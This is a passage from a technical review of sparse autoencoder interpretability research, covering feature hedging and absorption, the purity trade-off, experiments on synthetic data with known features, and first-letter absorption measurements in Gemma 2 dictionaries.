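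The bias also explains why hedging follows the sign of the correlation. Take a latent that fires at strength 1 whenever $f_1$ is present and stays off otherwise. It can contribute only one fixed amount of $f_2$, and the bias contributes another, so the reconstruction contains one value of $f_2$ when the latent is off and one when it is on. Squared error is lowest when each value is the average of $f_2$ in its group. The bias therefore takes $P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$, and the latent's decoder takes the difference,

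$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1).$$

This difference is positive for positively correlated features, negative for negatively correlated ones and zero for independent ones. Applied to the four kinds of relation that Chanin and colleagues studied, it gives:

| Relation | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{no } f_1)$ | $f_2$ in the bias | $f_2$ in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
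| Parent and child | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

If the bias holds the averages of features without latents, it should shrink as a dictionary widens and more features get their own latents. Chanin and colleagues tested this on a dictionary for Gemma 2 that they grew in stages to about 131,000 latents. The bias shrank until the dictionary had roughly 2,000 to 4,000 latents, then grew again. The researchers suspected that many small random changes had accumulated but were unsure, so the size of the bias is not yet a reliable sign of how much a dictionary leaves out.

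### Correlation or co-occurrence

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that blending depends on how often two features appear together, and that correlation is at best a proxy for this. By their account, uncorrelated features can blend and strongly correlated ones can stay separate.

The correlation and co-occurrence accounts make different predictions about language models. Most pairs of concepts rarely appear in the same text, so they are slightly negatively correlated. If correlation drives the blending, nearly every latent should contain small traces of nearly every feature that has no latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a "French poetry" latent with a negative component of "Harry Potter". If co-occurrence drives the blending, it should be concentrated in pairs that often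 appear together.

Mencattini and colleagues prove their results in a simplified model where concepts have orthogonal directions and strength 1, the dictionary has no biases, and each latent contains a concept either fully or not at all. With two features and one latent, a pure latent for $f_1$ makes an error of 1 whenever $f_2$ appears. A latent for $f_1 + f_2$ makes an error of 1 whenever exactly one of them appears. The combined latent therefore has lower average error when $p_{11} > p_{10}$, meaning that $f_2$ is present on more than half of the inputs that contain $f_1$. This condition differs from positive correlation, which means that $f_2$ is more common with $f_1$ than without it.

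The missing biases turn out to explain the claim about zero correlation. Return to the first example and let $f_2$ also appear alone on 15 percent of inputs. It is now present on 25 percent of the inputs with $f_1$ and 25 percent of those without, so the features are independent, although they still appear together as often as before. With no bias, and with a latent that can contain any amount of each feature, the second-moment matrix becomes

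$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the best latent is $0.894 f_1 + 0.447 f_2$. Its average error is 0.200, against 0.250 for the pure latent. Co-occurrence has produced a strong blend without any correlation.

Adding a bias reverses this result. A pure latent with a bias of $0.25 f_2$ has an error of 0.1875, and no one-latent dictionary can do better. Reconstructions from one latent and a bias lie on a straight line, and the line that best fits these inputs is parallel to $f_1$.

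The same holds when latents must contain a feature fully or not at all. If two independent features each appear on 60 percent of inputs, a combined latent has an error of 0.48, compared with 0.60 for a pure latent for $f_1$. Adding a bias of $f_2$ to the pure latent lowers its error to 0.40. For two independent features, a pure latent with a bias of this kind always does at least as well as a combined latent.

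Biases don't explain the claim that strongly correlated features can stay separate. That claim depends on the rule that a latent contains a concept fully or not at all. In the original parent-and-child example, the correlation is 0.41, but the child is present in only a quarter of the parent's appearances, so the all-or-nothing model keeps the latent pure. A latent that can include a fraction of the child will do so. The all-or-nothing model also can't produce negative blends, because it has no negative weights.

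### When the dictionary has enough latents but may use too few

Co-occurrence matters when a dictionary can use only a few latents on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso analyze two features and two latents, with tied weights, no biases, and only one latent allowed to fire at a time. They prove that a blended latent gives a lower loss if the features ever appear together.

The dictionary hedges even though it is wide enough for both features, and the eigenvector calculation shows why. The second latent handles inputs that contain only $f_2$, which leaves the first with the inputs that contain $f_1$, alone or with $f_2$. These inputs give the same matrix as in the first example, so the first latent tilts by the same amount and the error again falls from 0.100 to 0.070.

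Adding a bias doesn't fix this. In the version with independent features, the best pure dictionary with a bias has an error of about 0.086, compared with 0.070 for the blend. Because of the limit, the dictionary drops $f_2$ only on inputs where $f_1$ is also present, so the dropped part of $f_2$ is correlated with $f_1$ even though $f_2$ itself isn't.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK dictionaries on five synthetic features. The dictionaries had an L0 of 1.8, while the data had an average of 2 features present. They saw no blending at zero correlation, and otherwise the sign of the blend matched the sign of the correlation. Uncorrelated features may not have blended because BatchTopK discards the weakest activations across a whole batch, so whether a feature gets dropped depends less on what else is in the same input.

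Mencattini and colleagues also argue that splitting isn't confined to wide dictionaries, and that hedging and splitting both come from the need to keep error low while using few active latents. Their main example has three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and two latents. They compare pure latents for $j$ and $k$ with two alternatives. When both latents may fire at once:

- A hedged dictionary replaces the latent for $j$ with one for $i + j$. This wins when $i$ is present on more than half of the inputs that contain $j$.
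- A split dictionary has one latent for $i + j$ together and one for $j$ without $i$. This wins when inputs containing only $i$ and $j$ are more common than all inputs containing $k$, apart from those containing all three concepts.

The split dictionary drops $k$ to make room for a combination of features, a trade that Till described under an L1 penalty. Its two latents represent two cases of one concept, though they look like separate findings, and coverage falls because $k$ is missing.

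This example supports their claim about narrow dictionaries better than their claim about the joint cause. A dictionary with two latents can't have more than two active, so a limit of two never constrains it. Squared error and the shortage of latents alone therefore cause the hedging and splitting here. Reducing the limit to one makes hedging easier, because the combined latent is then the better solution if $i$ and $j$ appear together more often than $j$ appears without $i$ or $k$.

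### What it costs to insist on pure latents

Mencattini and colleagues present these results as a trade-off among three quantities. The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, which is L0. The distortion $D$ is the average squared error. The third is polysemanticity, the degree to which latents mix concepts. To measure it, they take each latent's highest squared cosine with any true concept, subtract that from 1, and average over the latents:

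$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(\hat v_i, v_\ell)\right).$$

Here $m$ is the width, $\hat v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $v_\ell$ is the direction of concept $\ell$. A pure dictionary scores 0. The hedged latent in the first example scores 0.084, and an equal mixture of two concepts scores 0.5.

For pure dictionaries in their model, the rate and the distortion always add up to the same total:

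$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\|c\|_0,$$

where $\|c\|_0$ is the number of concepts present on an input. Each concept present is either reconstructed by one active latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or missed, which adds 1 to the distortion. In the first example an input contains 0.5 concepts on average. The pure parent latent has a rate of 0.4 and a distortion of 0.1, which add up to 0.5. The hedged latent has the same rate and a distortion of 0.07, so it gets below the total that every pure dictionary must pay.

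The gap can be much larger. Suppose the parent appears alone on 10 percent of inputs and with the child on 30 percent. A single latent for both features, firing only when both are present, has a rate of 0.3 and a distortion of 0.1. A pure latent for the parent has a higher rate, 0.4, and a higher distortion, 0.3. Because inputs contain 0.7 concepts on average, a pure dictionary needs a rate of at least 0.6 to match the distortion of 0.1. That is double the rate of the combined latent, and it requires a second latent. Mencattini and colleagues call this extra rate a tax on purity and prove that it applies whenever the best dictionary at a given rate mixes concepts and a pure one can match its error.

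They also prove, without these assumptions, that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a stricter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, and it doesn't rule out that rate and distortion stay the same. To test whether they get worse in training, the researchers trained TopK dictionaries on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, using different limits and different penalties on impurity. Purer dictionaries had worse combinations of rate and distortion. The researchers also apply the trade-off to published metrics for real dictionaries.

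Even a perfect purity score wouldn't make a feature count trustworthy. A pure dictionary with $m$ latents represents at most $m$ concepts, and its error is at least the summed frequency of the rest. Its error is lowest when it keeps the most common concepts and leaves out the rare ones. A dictionary whose latents all point at the same concept also gets a perfect score of 0, as Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge, so the score doesn't measure coverage or detect duplicates.

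They conclude that lowering polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data, rather than the architecture or the optimizer. This is right within their model but too strong for dictionaries in general, because the two-feature example shows that a bias can both remove a blend and reduce error.

### When a missing feature can stay missing

Dorrell's analysis covers dictionaries with a bias and an L1 penalty, so its results on missing features don't depend on the simplifications above. Dorrell examines the residual, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and checks whether an existing latent could lower the loss by reconstructing some of it.

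Suppose the residual contains a missing feature with direction $u$. Let $s$ be its strength on each input after subtracting the average, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that strength. A latent with decoder direction $w$ could vary its own activation in step with $s$. This improves the reconstruction to the extent that $w$ and $u$ align. As in Dorrell's condition on pairs, though, keeping activations from going negative may mean raising them elsewhere, which adds to the L1 penalty. Dorrell shows that the missing feature can stay in the residual only if

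$$\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\, s_{\min} \;\leq\; -\cos(w, u) \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\, s_{\max},$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values of $s$ on inputs where the latent is off, and $\lambda$ is half the penalty coefficient.

This condition is easy to satisfy for a feature that is present on some inputs and absent on others while the latent is off. Suppose the missing feature has strength 1 on 10 percent of inputs, including some where the latent is off, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The bounds are then about −0.11 and 1, so the feature can stay missing unless its direction has a cosine above 0.11 with the latent's. A larger penalty widens the range, so the dictionary can leave out more features.

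The range shrinks to a point for a child of the latent's own feature. "Labrador" is always absent when "dog" is off, so $s$ has only one value in that case, and only one exact cosine would satisfy the condition.

Suppose, as before, that dogs appear on 40 percent of inputs, a quarter of them are labradors, and the penalty is very small. If the "dog" latent fires equally on every dog, its best decoder direction is proportional to the average dog, $f_1 + 0.25 f_2$. The residual still contains $+0.75 f_2$ on labradors, $-0.25 f_2$ on other dogs and nothing elsewhere. The value of $s$ with the latent off is 0, so the condition requires a cosine of 0 between the latent and the "labrador" direction, but the actual cosine is 0.24. The latent can therefore lower the loss by firing more strongly on labradors than on other dogs. This puts "labrador" into the encoder as well as the decoder, even though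 the two features are at right angles in the network.

Looser hierarchies are less of a problem. In Dorrell's example, "yellow" reaches full strength only in "daytime" but appears weakly at other times. This gives the range some width, and the missing "yellow" feature disturbs the "daytime" latent only if their directions point partly away from each other.

Giving "labrador" its own latent doesn't produce a clean "dog" latent either, because the condition on pairs then requires an optimal "dog" latent to be inactive on at least some labradors.

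## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

The proofs describe dictionaries with the lowest possible loss, but training may not find them. To see what training finds, researchers choose a set of feature directions, build artificial activations from them, train a dictionary on those activations and compare its latents with the chosen directions. They cannot make this comparison with a language model because its true features are unknown.

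In a synthetic experiment, the experimenter chooses how many features there are, how often each appears, how much their directions overlap and which ones are nested. For language models, all of these are unknown. A synthetic experiment can therefore show that a particular arrangement of features produces absorption or hedging, but not how common that arrangement is in a real network. Most of these experiments also assume that every feature is a single direction, which may not be true of every concept.

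### Scoring directions and scoring firing

Direction scores compare the dictionary's decoder directions with the true feature directions, and count a feature as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity with it above a cutoff, typically between 0.8 and 0.95. Firing scores treat each latent as a detector for its feature. The usual one is F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and equals 1 only if both are perfect.

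These scores can disagree about the same dictionary. In the fully absorbed dictionary from the proof about $\delta$, the parent's latent has the right decoder direction, so a direction score counts the parent as recovered. A firing score falls only slightly, to an F1 of 0.89, because the latent has a recall of 80 percent and no false alarms. Neither score is sensitive to mild hedging. The hedged latent in the one-latent calculation has a cosine similarity of 0.957 with the parent and fires on exactly the right inputs.

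*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) applies both kinds of score to hierarchies. Its data contain 3,072 features in 512 dimensions, arranged in 1,024 families of one parent and two children. A family counts as recovered if three different latents match its members with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The test removes the parent's direction from each child feature and its latent before comparing them, so a child's latent that has absorbed the parent still passes. The firing test requires an F1 of at least 0.8, which a latent with no false positives reaches at a recall of two thirds. A parent's latent could therefore miss a third of the parent's occurrences and still count as recovered.

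### Nested features open a gap

The original absorption experiment, in *A is for Absorption*, used only four features, all orthogonal, in a 50-dimensional space. One appeared on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each, always with strength 1. Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary with four latents on 100 million inputs, using an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.00003.

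When the features appeared independently, the dictionary learned one latent per feature, and every encoder and decoder direction was correct. The researchers then changed only the second feature, which still appeared on 5 percent of inputs but only when the first was present. The first feature's latent kept its correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. The latents for the other two features did not change.

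The activations agree closely with the proof. On an input with both features, the child's latent fired at 1.42 and the parent's latent stayed off. For full absorption with decoder directions of length 1, the proof gives $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the child's latent and 0 for the parent's.

Two variations produced partial absorption. In the first, the parent's strength varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the second, all strengths were fixed, but the child appeared without the parent in 5 percent of its occurrences. Sample inputs from the two runs look like this:

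| Run | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 95 percent co-occurrence | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

These numbers also fit the family of dictionaries in the proof. In the first run, whenever the child is present, the parent's latent fires at the parent's strength minus 0.78, or not at all if that is negative. This corresponds to $\delta = 0.78$. The child's latent should then fire at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$, and it does. The second run corresponds to $\delta = 0.33$, which gives 0.67 for the parent's latent and 1.05 for the child's when both features are present.

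Under partial absorption, a latent's recall depends on how strongly it must activate to count as firing. If the parent's strength in the first run follows a normal distribution, it drops below 0.78 on only about 1.4 percent of the inputs that contain the child. The parent's latent therefore has almost perfect recall if any activation above zero counts. If a researcher ignored activations below 0.25 as noise, the same latent would miss more than 60 percent of those inputs.

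The second run shows that absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. This pair easily passes Dorrell's condition because the child's latent sometimes fires alone, but the pair is still distorted. When the child appears without the parent, the reconstruction still includes about 0.3 of the parent's direction.

This got worse when the researchers raised the L1 penalty coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 in the same setting. The parent's latent stopped firing on inputs with both features, while the child's latent fired at 1.40 on those inputs and at 0.70 on inputs with only the child. The reconstruction misses half of the child's squared length when the child appears alone, but such inputs are rare enough that the reduction in activation outweighs the error.

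### Absorption without a penalty, and without separate encoders

Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK dictionary, which has no sparsity penalty, on 12 orthogonal features. Ten appeared independently on 15 percent of inputs each. The other two were a parent, which appeared on 40 percent of inputs, and a child, which appeared on 60 percent of the parent's inputs. Limited to an average of two latents per input, the dictionary learned a clear absorption pattern.

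This happens because an average input contains 2.14 features, slightly more than the dictionary can represent with one latent each. If the child's latent also represents the parent on inputs that contain both, the dictionary needs an average of only 1.90 latents per input and can reconstruct everything within its limit. A higher limit would remove this incentive, but the researchers caution that too high a limit also produces wrong latents in such a small dictionary.

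Tying the encoder and decoder weights prevents absorption, because a negative "short" component in the encoder of the "starts with S" latent would then also subtract "short" from the reconstruction.

Tied dictionaries recovered the nested features in the four-feature experiment. They also recovered them with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions necessarily overlap, but the reconstruction was no longer perfect. Tying doesn't help with hedging, since the one-latent calculation assumed tied weights and still produced a blend of features.

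### One latent and two features

The hedging experiments use even smaller dictionaries. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on two features at right angles in 50 dimensions. The first feature appeared on 25 percent of inputs, and the second appeared at rates that depended on whether the first was present:

| Relation | Second feature's rate when the first is present | Second feature's rate when the first is absent | What the latent mixed in | Did a stronger L1 penalty help? |
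|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing | Not needed |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | A positive amount | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A positive amount | Yes |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A negative amount | No |

The signs are the ones that squared error predicts.

The L1 penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated, because only then does mixing the second feature into the latent make it fire on more inputs. The second feature appears alone on 7.5 percent of inputs, so a latent with a positive component of it can fire on as many as 32.5 percent of inputs instead of 25 percent. The latent contained some of the second feature at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but none at 0.1.

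The researchers then gave the dictionary a second latent. Even with the weaker penalty, it recovered both features perfectly, whether their correlation was positive or negative, so the blending had come from a lack of width. For nested features, however, the second latent only replaces hedging with absorption. These small runs are the most direct evidence that hedging occurs in narrow dictionaries and absorption in wide ones. But width does not guarantee that a dictionary avoids hedging, since the five-feature runs in *Sparse but Wrong* produced blends when dictionaries were limited to too few active latents per input.

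Larger dictionaries blend more features at once. In one run, five latents had to represent 20 features with random correlations. Five were uncorrelated with one another and appeared on about 25 percent of inputs, while the other 15 appeared on about 10 percent. Each latent mainly learned one of the five common features but also contained components of the other 15. When the researchers raised the rate of the less common features to 15 percent, these components became much larger.

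They also changed the loss partway through training, from the squared length of the error to the length itself, which often has its minimum at the pure latent. This removed the blending in the one-latent cases and in the 20-feature data at the 10 percent rate, which supports the view that squaring the error causes hedging. The blending remained at the 15 percent rate, and when a parent never appeared without one of its children.

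### A setting where dictionaries recover almost nothing

In all of these experiments, the latents roughly match the features, though absorption or hedging distorts some of the latents. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a setting in which most latents never match a feature.

The experiment follows a protocol from MAIS, a research agenda by Lionel Levine. It was meant to map when a dictionary recovers the true features and when it merges nested ones. The data contain 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature appears in one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2, so an input contains about eight features when none are nested. The protocol divides the features into 128 pairs and varies the share of nested pairs from none to all.

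Plascencia varied this share, the L1 penalty and the width, which was 128, 256 or 512. The outcomes have strict definitions:

- The dictionary recovers the features if each one has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
- A latent merges two features if its direction is almost exactly a weighted sum of both and its cosine similarity with each is at most 0.9. The child's latent in a fully absorbed pair would usually qualify, since it points about halfway between the two.

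The full protocol has 165 combinations of settings with 20 random initializations each. Every training step uses all 262,144 training inputs, which makes the runs slow, so Plascencia ran only 10 of the combinations, which produced 200 dictionaries. None recovered all the features, and none contained a merged latent. Across the 200 dictionaries, only 0.42 percent of features had a matching latent of their own. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. The closest of 256 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.35, so the dictionaries had learned only a little about the features.

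The average squared reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of the average squared length of an input. Plascencia calls this combination of accurate reconstruction, poorly matched directions and very dense activity the diffuse phase.

Doubling the number of training steps at the best setting for width 256 raised the typical similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, the usual way of training dictionaries, reached the same result about 64 times faster, so Plascencia used it to run all 165 combinations, which added 3,300 dictionaries. None of them recovered all the features, and none merged any. The 1,100 dictionaries with 128 latents had too few to recover every feature, but the other 2,200 had enough.

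### Why these dictionaries failed

Plascencia suggests three reasons for the contrast with earlier experiments: more features are active at once, the training method is a plain L1 penalty without later refinements, and the criteria are stricter.

The first explanation fits the numbers best. In the four-feature experiment, an average input contained 0.4 features in a space of 50 dimensions. Plascencia's inputs contained between four and eight features in 64 dimensions. Between 75 and 123 of the dictionaries' latents were active on an average input, far more than the number of features, though this count includes extremely weak activations. In a 64-dimensional space, that many active latents can reconstruct nearly any input, whether or not they point along true features. The L1 penalty was meant to push the dictionary towards a sparser solution, but did so very slowly once the reconstruction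 was accurate.

The strict cutoff explains less of the low match count. With a looser cutoff of 0.90, and with one latent allowed to match several features, the best setting at width 256 still matched only about 23 of the 256 features. The best result at any width was about 34 features.

Nesting made almost no difference to the share of matched features, which peaked at 4.6 percent with no features nested and 4.5 percent with all of them nested. One reason may be that nested children are very rare in this protocol. Each appears on one input in 1,024, compared with one in 20 in the four-feature experiment. In the proof about $\delta$, the saving from absorption is proportional to how often the child appears, so the incentive for absorption is about 50 times weaker here. Nesting a feature also makes it appear less often, and Plascencia notes that the design can't separate the effect of nesting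 from the effect of lower frequency.

The results also show a gap between theory and training. Levine's agenda includes a proof that the best dictionary for two nested features merges them. That proof, like Dorrell's analysis, assumes the best possible activations for every input. A real sparse autoencoder has to compute its activations in one step with a simple encoder. Its training may also stop well short of the optimum, and absorption can only distort a latent that has already found its feature.

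### Reconstruction quality and feature counts

Plascencia's results show that reconstruction error, which researchers often use to judge whether a dictionary is wide enough, can be badly misleading. At width 256, the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features and reconstructed the data almost perfectly. Counting the latents would have given the right number of features by luck, but nearly every feature identified from them would have been wrong.

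Doubling the width to 512, with half of the pairs nested and the same penalty, raised the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent, or about nine features. No change in the penalty or in nesting had as large an effect. The count got worse, however, because the dictionary now had twice as many latents as features, and in 5 of the 20 runs at least two latents matched the same feature. Reconstruction was nearly perfect at both widths, so it did not indicate which width was closer to the true number of features.

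The plain L1 penalty isn't the only cause of these problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four newer designs on 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. They gave each dictionary the correct width and number of active latents (20). They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces, and counted a feature as recovered if a latent matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

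When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features. (A Matryoshka dictionary is trained so that its first latents can reconstruct the input by themselves.) BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent. The two differ only in that BatchTopK applies the limit of 20 active latents on average and TopK applies it to every input, so a small change in training can greatly affect how many features a dictionary recovers. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to settle on other solutions.

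A second dataset, with a few common features and many rare ones, is closer to what researchers expect in language models. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature occurrences in the data. Explained variance can therefore be fairly high while coverage is very low, because common features contribute most of the variance and coverage counts every feature equally.

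These features were independent, so neither hierarchy nor correlation between them can explain the failures. A dictionary's feature count can be misleading even without absorption or hedging.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

The largest of these experiments, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), combines overlapping directions, correlation and hierarchy in a public synthetic dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features' base rates range from 0.05 to 40 percent, and an average input contains 34 features. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. Each parent has up to four children, only one of which can appear at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The features' directions overlap about as much as a billion random directions would in a 2,000-dimensional space.

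They trained five designs with 4,096 latents each and between 15 and 45 latents active per input. The best was a Matryoshka dictionary, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. The probes had two advantages, since they learned from labelled examples and the researchers tuned a separate firing threshold for each feature. Still, their scores show that simple linear detectors can identify these features from the activations, so missing information doesn't explain the dictionaries' lower scores.

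Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) raised recall and lowered precision, as it does in dictionaries for language models. A researcher could therefore change how complete a latent looks just by changing L0.

The benchmark also gives two more examples of reconstruction quality pointing the wrong way:

- When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlation between features, most dictionaries explained more of the variance, but their F1 scores fell slightly. Hedging would have this effect.
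- Matching pursuit, a design that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its F1 fell. The researchers conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between feature directions.

The main result on hierarchy is that the ranking of designs doesn't seem to depend on one particular tree shape. In a variant with trees up to six levels below the root and two children per parent, Matryoshka dictionaries still had the best scores for matching features, and the standard L1 dictionary did poorly on every measure. This variant doesn't separate the damage done by hierarchy from the damage done by overlap. A version without any hierarchy would be a better test of that.

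The benchmark doesn't test the effect of width, because all the dictionaries have 4,096 latents. The researchers chose a narrow width, reasoning that dictionaries for language models probably always have fewer latents than there are true features. This caps coverage at 25 percent. The scores don't reflect that cap, because F1 is averaged over the latents in the dictionary and the direction score is averaged over matched pairs. A dictionary with 4,096 perfect latents would therefore get perfect scores while missing 12,288 features.

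*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same dataset to test whether dictionaries that do well on scores researchers apply to language models also match the true features. It covers three scores, which measure how well a few latents can detect a concept or remove it from the model's activations. It doesn't cover the absorption rate.

### Crowding and the likely position of language models

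The experiments differ in many ways, but one difference lines up with how well the dictionaries did. It is the number of features active at once relative to the number of dimensions:

| Experiment | Features | Dimensions | Active features per 100 dimensions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, independent features | 4 | 50 | 0.8 | All features recovered |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 4.4 | Best average F1 about 0.88 |
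| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 6 to 13 | At most 4.6 percent of features matched |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 7 to 9 percent recovered by three designs, 43 percent by TopK |

Recovery is generally worse when the space is more crowded, but four experiments with different designs and scores can't establish a rule. Crowding also doesn't make recovery impossible, since TopK recovered equally common features almost perfectly at the same level of crowding as in the last row.

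Language models probably fall towards the less crowded end. The Gemma Scope dictionary with the "short" latent has 59 active latents on an average input, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, or about 2.6 per 100 dimensions. The number of active true features could be much higher if the dictionary misses many of them. But if the estimate is roughly right, dictionaries for language models should contain many latents that match real features, and absorption and hedging would be important sources of error in them. If instead most latents match no feature, as in Plascencia's runs, correcting for absorption would do little to make the feature count meaningful.

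## Measuring absorption in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so to measure absorption, researchers need a concept whose every instance they can identify without using the sparse autoencoder. Most of the evidence comes from one such concept, the first letter of a word.

### Spelling as a concept with known answers

*A is for Absorption*, by Chanin and colleagues, tests for absorption using the first letters of tokens. A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of strings, so it is possible to find every token that starts with a given letter. Having all the positive cases makes it possible to measure recall as well as precision, whereas nobody could compile a complete list for a concept like deception. Spelling also provides natural hierarchies, with words grouped under their first letters.

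The test requires a model that represents first letters. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model covered by Gemma Scope, reliably names the first letter of tokens of any length, though it is worse at spelling out longer tokens in full. The prompts contain a few worked examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by the same sentence for a new word, such as "dog", with the letter missing. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the new word's token and used 80 percent of the tokens for training and 20 percent for testing.

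They fitted a linear probe for each letter on the training tokens, then found the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with each probe. One latent, or at most a few, usually had a clearly higher similarity than the rest. Instead choosing the latent that best predicted the letter gave nearly identical results.

They repeated this for all the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents that were trained on the model's main activations, and none matched the probes' F1 scores. The letter latents in dictionaries with a low L0 were precise but missed many words, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 caught most words but also fired on many wrong ones. The average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the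 lowest L0.

As in the synthetic benchmark, the probes had the advantage of learning from labels, so a latent's lower F1 score isn't by itself evidence of absorption. The latent could also miss words because the dictionary never learned a clean direction for the letter.

### The missing "short"

The clearest failure is the "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short". This latent, number 6510 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, detects S words with an F1 of 0.81. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead.

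A latent's contribution to the S signal depends on its activation multiplied by the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe. Latent 1085 has a similarity of only 0.12, about a fifth that of latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation, setting one latent at a time to zero and measuring how the model's output changed. They added the dictionary's reconstruction error back in, so that only the ablated latent could cause a difference. They measured the logit (the raw score the model gives to a possible next token) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a drop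 of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter roughly 400-fold.

Latent 1085 also represents the word "short" itself, so the model might instead be working out the letter from the word. To test this, the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated only what was left. This had no significant effect, so the model was relying on the S component.

### The absorption rate

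A single word could be a curiosity. To count such cases across hundreds of dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues defined the absorption rate, which they compute for each letter as follows:

1. Train a classifier that can use only one latent, then two, then three, and so on. Each extra latent joins the letter's main latents if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This step prevents ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
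2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, draw a random sample of 200.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate the ablation effect of every latent. The researchers use integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids rerunning the model for each latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

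The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S words and the main latents miss 230 of them. If 150 of those misses pass the last step, the absorption rate is 15 percent. The other 80 are misses of some other kind.

The researchers set all three thresholds by hand after inspecting examples. They expect a range of other values to work about equally well:

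| Threshold | Value | Range expected to work |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in F1 that counts as splitting | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity between the absorbing latent and the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Lead over the next largest ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

Typical cases are far from the cutoffs. For the letter L, which has two main latents in one dictionary, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. Absorbing latents usually had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. But these ranges are the researchers' judgment, and they did not report how the absorption rate changes with each threshold. They recomputed the rate with a different logit measure, which compares the correct letter with the strongest wrong letter instead of the average, and the curves had nearly the same shape.

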